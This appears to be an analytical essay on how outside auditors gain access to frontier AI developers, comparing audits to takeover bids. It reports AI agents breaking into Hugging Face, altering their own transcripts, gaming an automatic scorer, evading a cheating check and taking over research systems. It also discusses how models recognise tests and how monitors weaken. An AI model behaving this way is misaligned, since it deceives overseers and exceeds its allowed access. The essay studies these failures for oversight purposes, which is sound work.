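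Despite these findings, AISI thinks monitoring still works when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, says that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening "faster than we anticipated". AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a May study based partly on 25 expert interviews, had already warned that this might happen.

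As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, outsiders lose less than insiders do, because developers often show customers only a summary of that reasoning, or none of it. An auditor generally has to negotiate for the full text. For instance, METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for ten business days. The decline makes such access less valuable, so outsiders' disadvantage shrinks even though they learn nothing more.

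### The case for looking inside

In a May 2026 proposal written with AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI, Apollo Research argues that auditors therefore need access to the model's internal activity. The argument begins with what each kind of access lets an auditor do about evaluation awareness.

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can tell that it behaved well but not why. If the auditor can also read the model's reasoning, they can count the runs in which it mentions a test. If they can edit that reasoning, as in the o3 experiment, they can estimate how much the mention affects the model's behavior. Access to internal activity can reveal when the model recognizes a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, this was about eight times as common as recognition that the model did mention. An auditor who can also alter the internal activity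 can suppress the recognition and see how the model behaves without it.

Apollo Research asks developers to give outside testers, at a minimum, access to the model's full written reasoning, its internal activity, and versions with fewer safeguards, along with the ability to retrain it. If a developer has a tool that suppresses the model's ability to recognize tests, Apollo Research says outside testers should be able to use it too. More generally, if the developer's own staff relied on a form of access, outside testers should get an equivalent unless the developer can show they don't need it. Apollo Research thinks isolated test environments could protect the developer's secrets, though researchers still have to work out the details.

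Apollo Research tests models for frontier developers, so it would benefit from its own recommendations. It also overstates one step of its argument when it asks testers to assume that recognising a black-box test always materially affects the result. The effect on o3 was large but less than twofold, and in Mythos Preview it was small for some kinds of misbehaviour. The argument is stronger without that assumption, because an auditor who can only see outputs usually doesn't know how large the effect is, and deeper access is the most direct way to find out.

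Even with deeper access, auditors may misjudge whether a model can tell it is being tested. Goyal and colleagues built lie detectors from models' internal activity, but the detectors were much less accurate on new kinds of lies. A detector for test recognition could have the same weakness, since researchers build it from examples of tests and non-tests that they chose themselves. It might learn the style of those examples and fail to detect when a model recognises a different kind of test.

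Tools that describe internal activity in English can be wrong too. *White-Box Interpretability*, also part of the summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic allowed for this by giving more weight to ideas that appeared in the tool's output at many points in the same text. This guards against random errors but not consistent ones.

The results of suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested are also hard to interpret. If the model behaves just as well afterwards, it may be trustworthy, or the researchers may have suppressed only part of that recognition. If it behaves worse, the change may have damaged something else it needs to behave well. Researchers can check for damage by making equally large changes unrelated to tests, but they have no similarly simple way to check whether some recognition remains.

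### Logs that the model can reach

Auditors also rely on transcripts of what a model did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some of their own transcripts, with small-scale alterations in about 7% of those examined.

The researchers found only obvious alterations. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out, so 7% is a minimum. Whenever the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not a human investigator. That is only a little reassuring, because an altered record misleads anyone who reads it.

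A bidder who suspects fraud needs bank statements as well as the managers' accounts, and an auditor of an AI system can look for a second record that the model couldn't change. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' transcripts and a copy of the messages that agents had left for one another on a message board. They picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed.

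Comparing two records can reveal that something is missing from one of them, but not that something is missing from both. The comparison is most convincing when the second record comes from equipment the model can't reach, such as a network device that logs every connection. An auditor who receives transcripts should therefore ask which system wrote them and whether the model could write to that system. Only the developer can answer these questions, and it may not know the answers after a break-in.

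Even a complete record has to be read, and there was too much here for people to get through, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents being investigated. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have lied without their noticing. An auditor could reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer and by planting a few known incidents in the transcripts to see whether it reports them.

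An outsider who queries a released model has an advantage here, because the outsider's own computer records each question and answer, and a model that only returns text can't change that record. The outsider therefore knows who wrote the record, though it contains far less than the developer's transcripts.

### Ordinary use

An outsider may also be better placed than an official tester to see how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested. The researchers who caught Volkswagen tested its cars on ordinary roads. A hostile bidder can visit the target's shops as a customer, and an outsider can give a model real work through an ordinary account. ChatGPT users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in ordinary use after OpenAI's tests had missed it. An outsider could also ask businesses to share records of what their AI agents did, with their customers' permission.

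Reading ordinary conversations works best for finding common faults. Most people never put a model in a position where it could do something very harmful, so an outsider might read millions of these conversations without learning how the model would behave in that position. The developer also has far more records of ordinary use than any outsider could collect.

Real use doesn't always look real to the model, either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are working for actual users. The situations in which an auditor most wants to know what a model would do, such as finding a stolen password, also look like tests.

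But an outsider can measure part of the effect with queries alone, by giving a model the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. The two forms would have to be alike in every other way that affects the model's behaviour. If the difference in behaviour were as large as in the o3 experiment, 13.2% against 24.2%, about 200 runs of each form would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A clear difference would be good evidence that the model behaves better in tests. If there were no difference, the model might be behaving consistently, or it might have recognised both forms as tests.

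## What does partial access give an auditor, and on what terms?

Auditors can't answer every question about a model with an ordinary user account, so they negotiate for more access. They usually get more than a hostile bidder, who sees nothing private, but less than a friendly one, who sees most of the books. How much they get depends on what they can offer or threaten, and it comes with conditions on what they may examine and disclose.

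### Getting in

A hostile bidder has some leverage over a reluctant board. It can offer money, as BASF did to see Engelhard's books, or appeal to the shareholders, who can sell to the bidder or vote the board out. If it already owns shares in a Delaware company, it can also ask a court for company records, but it needs a proper purpose and usually gets only formal documents such as board minutes.

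A voluntary auditor has none of this and depends on the developer's consent. It can offer credibility, which matters most to a developer in trouble. OpenAI agreed to let in outside investigators on 29 July 2026, eight days after it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a less urgent reason for letting evaluators in. Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

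The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and access to a model without the developer's consent, and fine the developer if it refuses. Few other public bodies have this power over frontier models. Britain's AISI, for example, tests models by agreement with their developers.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case of partial access is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI models under control.

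OpenAI first invited them for two days. They returned in early August because their first report had raised questions about how OpenAI put the data together, and again in mid-August because their second report had noted that the data was incomplete. By the end they had a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' full written reasoning. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

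The extra visits changed the findings. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. From these they could learn how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not how many agents saw the message board and did not join the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts (some duplicates), and included every agent that a simple search linked to the main board. The investigators had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, which had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

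Hugging Face could see the attack from its own systems but not the reasons for it, which Wijk and colleagues could read. About 1,200 agents used the board over five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some sought out agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to risk their own tasks so that the rest could learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had read the paper describing the hacking test, decided that the scorer would search their transcripts for cheating, and tried to get round that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set it up.

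No outsider could have learned any of this by querying GPT-5.6 Sol. The outside investigators found things in OpenAI's files that its own staff were still piecing together, and OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work. A friendly bidder, by contrast, mostly learns what the target's managers could have told it.

Six of the seven questions covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed. That was a fair question, and the answer was largely yes, because many of the tasks were impossible. It was also the question most likely to shift attention from the models to the test.

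The agreement excluded the earlier trouble in training, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's research systems, the state of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans for repairs. It also omitted three questions from a list METR had previously published for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's customers would probably most like those three answered.

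The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and trust what OpenAI sent. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. But most seemed to be missing a small amount of the agent's activity, and some appeared to be cut off early.

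OpenAI paid Wijk and colleagues nothing, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, or roughly $67,000 for each day on site. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It cut some details of how the main model was trained and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. In return, they could describe the terms and say whether the cuts mattered. They wrote that, except where marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

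The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent". But METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting anyone in. They stand by their conclusions but admit that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, and readers can't check which ones.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

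METR spent longer at Anthropic, trying to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI.

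METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it wrote privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers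 than "less than two".

Neither version was false, and the numbers barely differ. But a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was confident of being below its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Takeover bidders face the same asymmetry of information, and METR overcame it as a friendly bidder would, by reading the nonpublic version with the company's consent.

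Other readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR could only list which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

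A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy may be a reason not to publish something but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

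Even full access wouldn't have settled everything. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### Who sees, who publishes and who can redact

On 15 October, while METR was still at work, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got desks, company equipment, and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. A month later, OpenAI described its own version in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems), and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally).

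| | What the outsider sees | Who publishes | Who can redact or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The agents' message board, about 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | The investigators | OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and the investigators could say whether it mattered |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | METR | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions within set categories and decides what belongs in them |
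| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, November 2026 | Whatever each assessor's agreed scope covers | Each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| European Commission, since August 2026 | Documents and the model itself, including source code, on demand | The Commission | The developer has no veto, but the Commission must protect trade secrets |

The voluntary terms have improved quickly. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post before METR could publish it (METR, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI could only redact facts. On paper, Anthropic's redaction rights are even narrower, limited to set categories. But its staff still decide what fits those categories, and METR published its report on research speed under the older, broader right to redact anything non-public.

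Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, officials who work inside the largest American banks. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their agency can order it to change how it does business, but the law keeps the examiners' ratings confidential. METR, by contrast, can tell the public what it thinks but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't, because it has too few people and Anthropic could take away any authority it has at will. Developers could do the same in every voluntary arrangement in the table. This matters most if an audit goes badly, because the developer then has the strongest reason to end the arrangement and the public has the strongest reason to want it to continue.

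The European Commission's powers come closest to those of the bank examiners. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the European market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to examine the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though that argument wouldn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. A voluntary auditor can examine unreleased models that the regulator may have no right to see, as long as it keeps the developer's goodwill.

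### What an auditor gives up by signing

A bidder who signs a confidentiality agreement can lose the option of turning hostile. In 2010 Martin Marietta and Vulcan, the two largest American producers of crushed stone and gravel, exchanged confidential information to discuss a merger, under agreements that limited its use to a transaction "between" the two companies. Vulcan lost interest, and in December 2011 Martin Marietta made a hostile offer and nominated its own candidates for Vulcan's board.

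Vulcan's lawyers argued that a hostile bid wasn't a transaction between the companies, because only one of them wanted it. The Delaware Court of Chancery agreed in May 2012. It found that Martin Marietta had used the confidential information to plan its bid and had disclosed some of it. The court barred the company from pursuing the bid for four months, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision. Bidders often sign a "standstill", a promise not to make an unwelcome offer for a set time. Martin Marietta hadn't signed one, but the limits on its use of the information had much the same effect.

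An auditor could face the same problem. Suppose a researcher spends a week in a developer's offices and reads about a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. Six months later, the researcher finds a similar prompt by querying the released model and wants to publish it. The developer can say that the researcher knew where to look, and the researcher may be unable to prove otherwise, whereas someone who had never visited could have published freely.

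An auditor can reduce this danger before signing. The agreement can list publication as a permitted use of the information and exempt anything the auditor finds independently. The auditor can also file a dated list of what it already knows and the tests it plans to run. The safest course is probably to use two groups that don't discuss the model with each other, one with inside access and one with only public access.

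Companies do something similar when competitors merge. Competition law stops a buyer from seeing a rival's current prices or customer terms before the deal closes, because the deal might collapse and leave the two companies competing with each other's confidential information. They therefore appoint a "clean team", usually outside lawyers and consultants, to read the sensitive files and give the buyer only a summary, such as the total expected savings.

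METR is in a similar position when it reads Anthropic's secrets and tells the public that research has roughly doubled in speed. It also holds the secrets of several rival developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). To keep these secrets apart, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

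But the buyer in a merger chooses its clean team, pays it and can sue it for bad work. The public neither chose nor paid METR and could not sue it, and METR needed the developer's agreement to get access.

### An equal-information rule for auditors

Under Rule 21.3 of Britain's Takeover Code, a target company that gives information to one bidder must give the same information to any other genuine bidder that asks for it, even one its board doesn't like. The target can make the newcomer sign a confidentiality agreement, but not a stricter one than the favoured bidder signed. The newcomer has to ask specific questions and can't just request everything its rival received.

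If a similar rule applied to AI, a developer that showed its internal test results to one auditor would have to show them to any other qualified auditor who asked. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a sympathetic auditor and keep out critics. It would also let a second auditor check how the first interpreted ambiguous evidence. At present, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do this for most of the evidence on research speed. OpenAI's four embedded assessors may not be able to check one another either, because each has its own agreed scope.

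Each additional auditor increases the risk of a leak. If each one independently has a 2% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak rises from 2% with one auditor to about 10% with five (1 − 0.98⁵). A developer that expects to have to show the same file to five auditors may decide not to show it to the first.

The rule would also put no pressure on the most secretive developers. Just as a British target that has shown its books to nobody need not show them to a hostile bidder, a developer that let no auditors in would not have to share anything. The rule would therefore work best if every frontier developer also had to provide some minimum level of access.

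The requirement to ask specific questions would need changing as well. A bidder has a good idea of what a company's books contain because most companies keep similar records, but an auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 would have had to know to ask about notes on an internal software server. A better rule for AI would entitle the second auditor to a list of what the first had seen. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a genuine auditor, as the Takeover Panel does for bidders in British takeovers. Under the European Code of Practice, developers themselves set the criteria for evaluators.

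### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The claim "we were audited" is vague, and researchers have proposed scales to make it more specific. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sets out three access levels for European rules and pairs each level of access to the model with a matching amount of information about it, ranging from a little for black-box access to a lot for white-box access.

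Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's result rather than how much access the auditor had. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer were trying to deceive the auditor. Nobody can yet achieve the highest assurance level. An auditor could have the weights, which is the highest level of access, and still provide little assurance if the developer had handed over the wrong ones.

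By that standard, the OpenAI investigation had deep access but fairly modest assurance. The investigators read the agents' private reasoning, which few outsiders do, but OpenAI collected the records and chose the dates. Their random check that the transcripts covered the message board raised the assurance somewhat, because its result didn't rest on OpenAI's word alone.

### Looking without taking

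Developers' strongest objection to deeper access is that weights and training methods are easy to copy and can't be recovered once copied. The simplest answer is for the auditor to work in the developer's building, on the developer's computers, and leave with only approved notes. METR did this at both companies.

This protects secrets fairly well, but the developer can watch the auditor work. If an auditor suddenly searches the logs for a particular server, the developer learns what the auditor suspects. A takeover target can learn what a bidder suspects in the same way, because a data room normally records which documents each bidder opens.

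Auditors can also submit questions about data that the developer keeps private. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a project in which outside researchers asked their own questions about how people use Claude. Anthropic kept the raw conversations, ran the analysis on its own computers and reviewed every result before releasing it. This protects users' privacy and gives outsiders evidence of ordinary use, which they badly lack. But outsiders learn little from the results if they don't trust Anthropic to run the analysis correctly.

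Cryptography could replace some of this trust, and the most practical tool is a commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one number in the file changes the string completely. If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights on the day of release, an auditor who sees the weights a year later can confirm they are the same. A developer could also publish a hash of its logs every day, adding the previous day's hash to the logs before hashing them, so that nobody could remove an old entry without causing a mismatch with the published hashes.

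A commitment would have helped the investigators at OpenAI, who couldn't entirely rule out that agents had deleted something from the message board before OpenAI copied it. It wouldn't have helped with the agents' false transcript entries, because those were already false when the computer recorded them, and a hash would only have shown that they hadn't been changed since.

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could publish a hash of a model's weights and then prove that a given answer came from those weights. An auditor could then verify whether they were querying the model described in the system card.

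These proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes each, proving 10,000 answers would take one machine about 104 days, and frontier models are far larger. Faster methods have appeared since, but a developer would probably still prove only a random sample of answers. Each proof would show only which weights produced an answer, so an auditor would still have to work out whether the model was safe.

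Secure hardware is much faster. Some chips have a sealed area, called an enclave, that runs a program without letting the computer's owner see inside or interfere. An auditor could use an enclave to run secret test questions on a developer's secret weights, and neither side would see the other's material. But in October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, which would normally be in the developer's own building during an audit, so the weakness is serious.

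### Depth and independence

An auditor who wants to see more usually has to get closer to the developer, which may make the auditor slower to criticise it. SE Gyges points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside.

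METR's independence is better protected financially. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for these assessments, though developers do give it free use of their models. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who uses Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices does depend on it in one sense, though probably not the sense Anthropic means.

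METR's record is some evidence that closeness to developers hasn't silenced it. In May 2026 METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI-run research, and Anthropic prepared changes. In November METR contradicted Anthropic on the warning threshold. But both disagreements were about how well Anthropic had argued that the risk was low, and METR also thought it was low. Nobody knows what would happen if METR judged the risk to be high in a model the developer was about to sell.

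Bank supervision is a discouraging precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its work. Beim reported in 2009 that examiners tended to defer to the banks they supervised, even though the examiners had legal authority.

Some invented figures show how much independence matters. Let π be the chance, before any audit, that a model has a serious hidden problem. Let d be the chance that the auditor finds the problem if it exists, and s the chance that the public then hears about it. If the audit reports nothing, the chance that the problem exists anyway is:

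π(1 − ds) / (1 − πds)

This example assumes that π, the chance of a serious problem before an audit, is 30%. An embedded auditor finds 80% of serious problems, but redactions and tact keep half of those from the public. After a clean report from this auditor, the chance of a serious problem is about 20%. An outsider finds only 35% but publishes everything, and a clean report from the outsider leaves the chance at about 22%. The public therefore gains almost nothing from the embedded auditor's much deeper access. If the embedded auditor could also publish everything, the chance of a problem after a clean report would fall to about 8%.

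Deep access may still make the model safer, because the developer gets the embedded auditor's private report in any case. An auditor may also be able to raise s without publishing any secrets, if it has the right to say that it found something serious and the developer won't let it describe the finding. METR negotiated roughly that right at both companies, and it is probably worth more than another week on site.

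Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said on the day of Anthropic's announcement that independence doesn't help an auditor who lacks the skill to do the audit, EconoTimes reports. She added that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating someone else's test may require the model's weights. Few people have the skill to audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or have friends who do. An auditor with no such ties might be easier to trust but less likely to find anything.

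### Reporting what remains unknown

An auditor can't allow for uncertainty by lowering a price, as a bidder can, so the uncertainty has to go into the report.

Accountants have long dealt with partial access. If a company won't let its accountants see enough evidence for one part of its accounts, they give a "qualified" opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, they issue a disclaimer, which gives no opinion at all. Banks and investors know what these terms mean and may refuse to lend to a company that receives either one.

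An AI auditor could use the same two verdicts, but it would also have to say why something is unknown, because the remedy depends on the reason.

| Why it is unknown | Example | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows and won't say | Unpublished test results | What the auditor asked for, what the developer refused, and which answer would change the verdict |
| The answer is in the developer's records, but nobody has looked | Transcripts that no search has picked out | Who chose the sample and how, and what share of the records it covers |
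| Nobody knows | How the model would act in a situation nobody has tried | A range or an upper limit, and the experiment that would narrow it |

METR's recent reports already do some of this. METR gives a range with its estimate of Anthropic's speed, says how much the estimate depends on redacted evidence, and describes the important gaps. Wijk and colleagues list the ways their AI assistants might have misled them.

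Readers can't learn from these reports how much uncertainty is too much. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model or add evidence for them. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks this is premature. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. AI auditors often have to decide what should count as safe while they assess whether a model is safe, whereas accountants can check a company's profit against rules their profession has agreed on.

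Cotra therefore wants the evidence published, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. On this view, an auditor's private judgment is a poor substitute, however well informed, and redactions do more harm than they appear to. When Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence, the public lost some of the grounds for one conclusion, and researchers lost material that could have helped them work out how to draw such conclusions.
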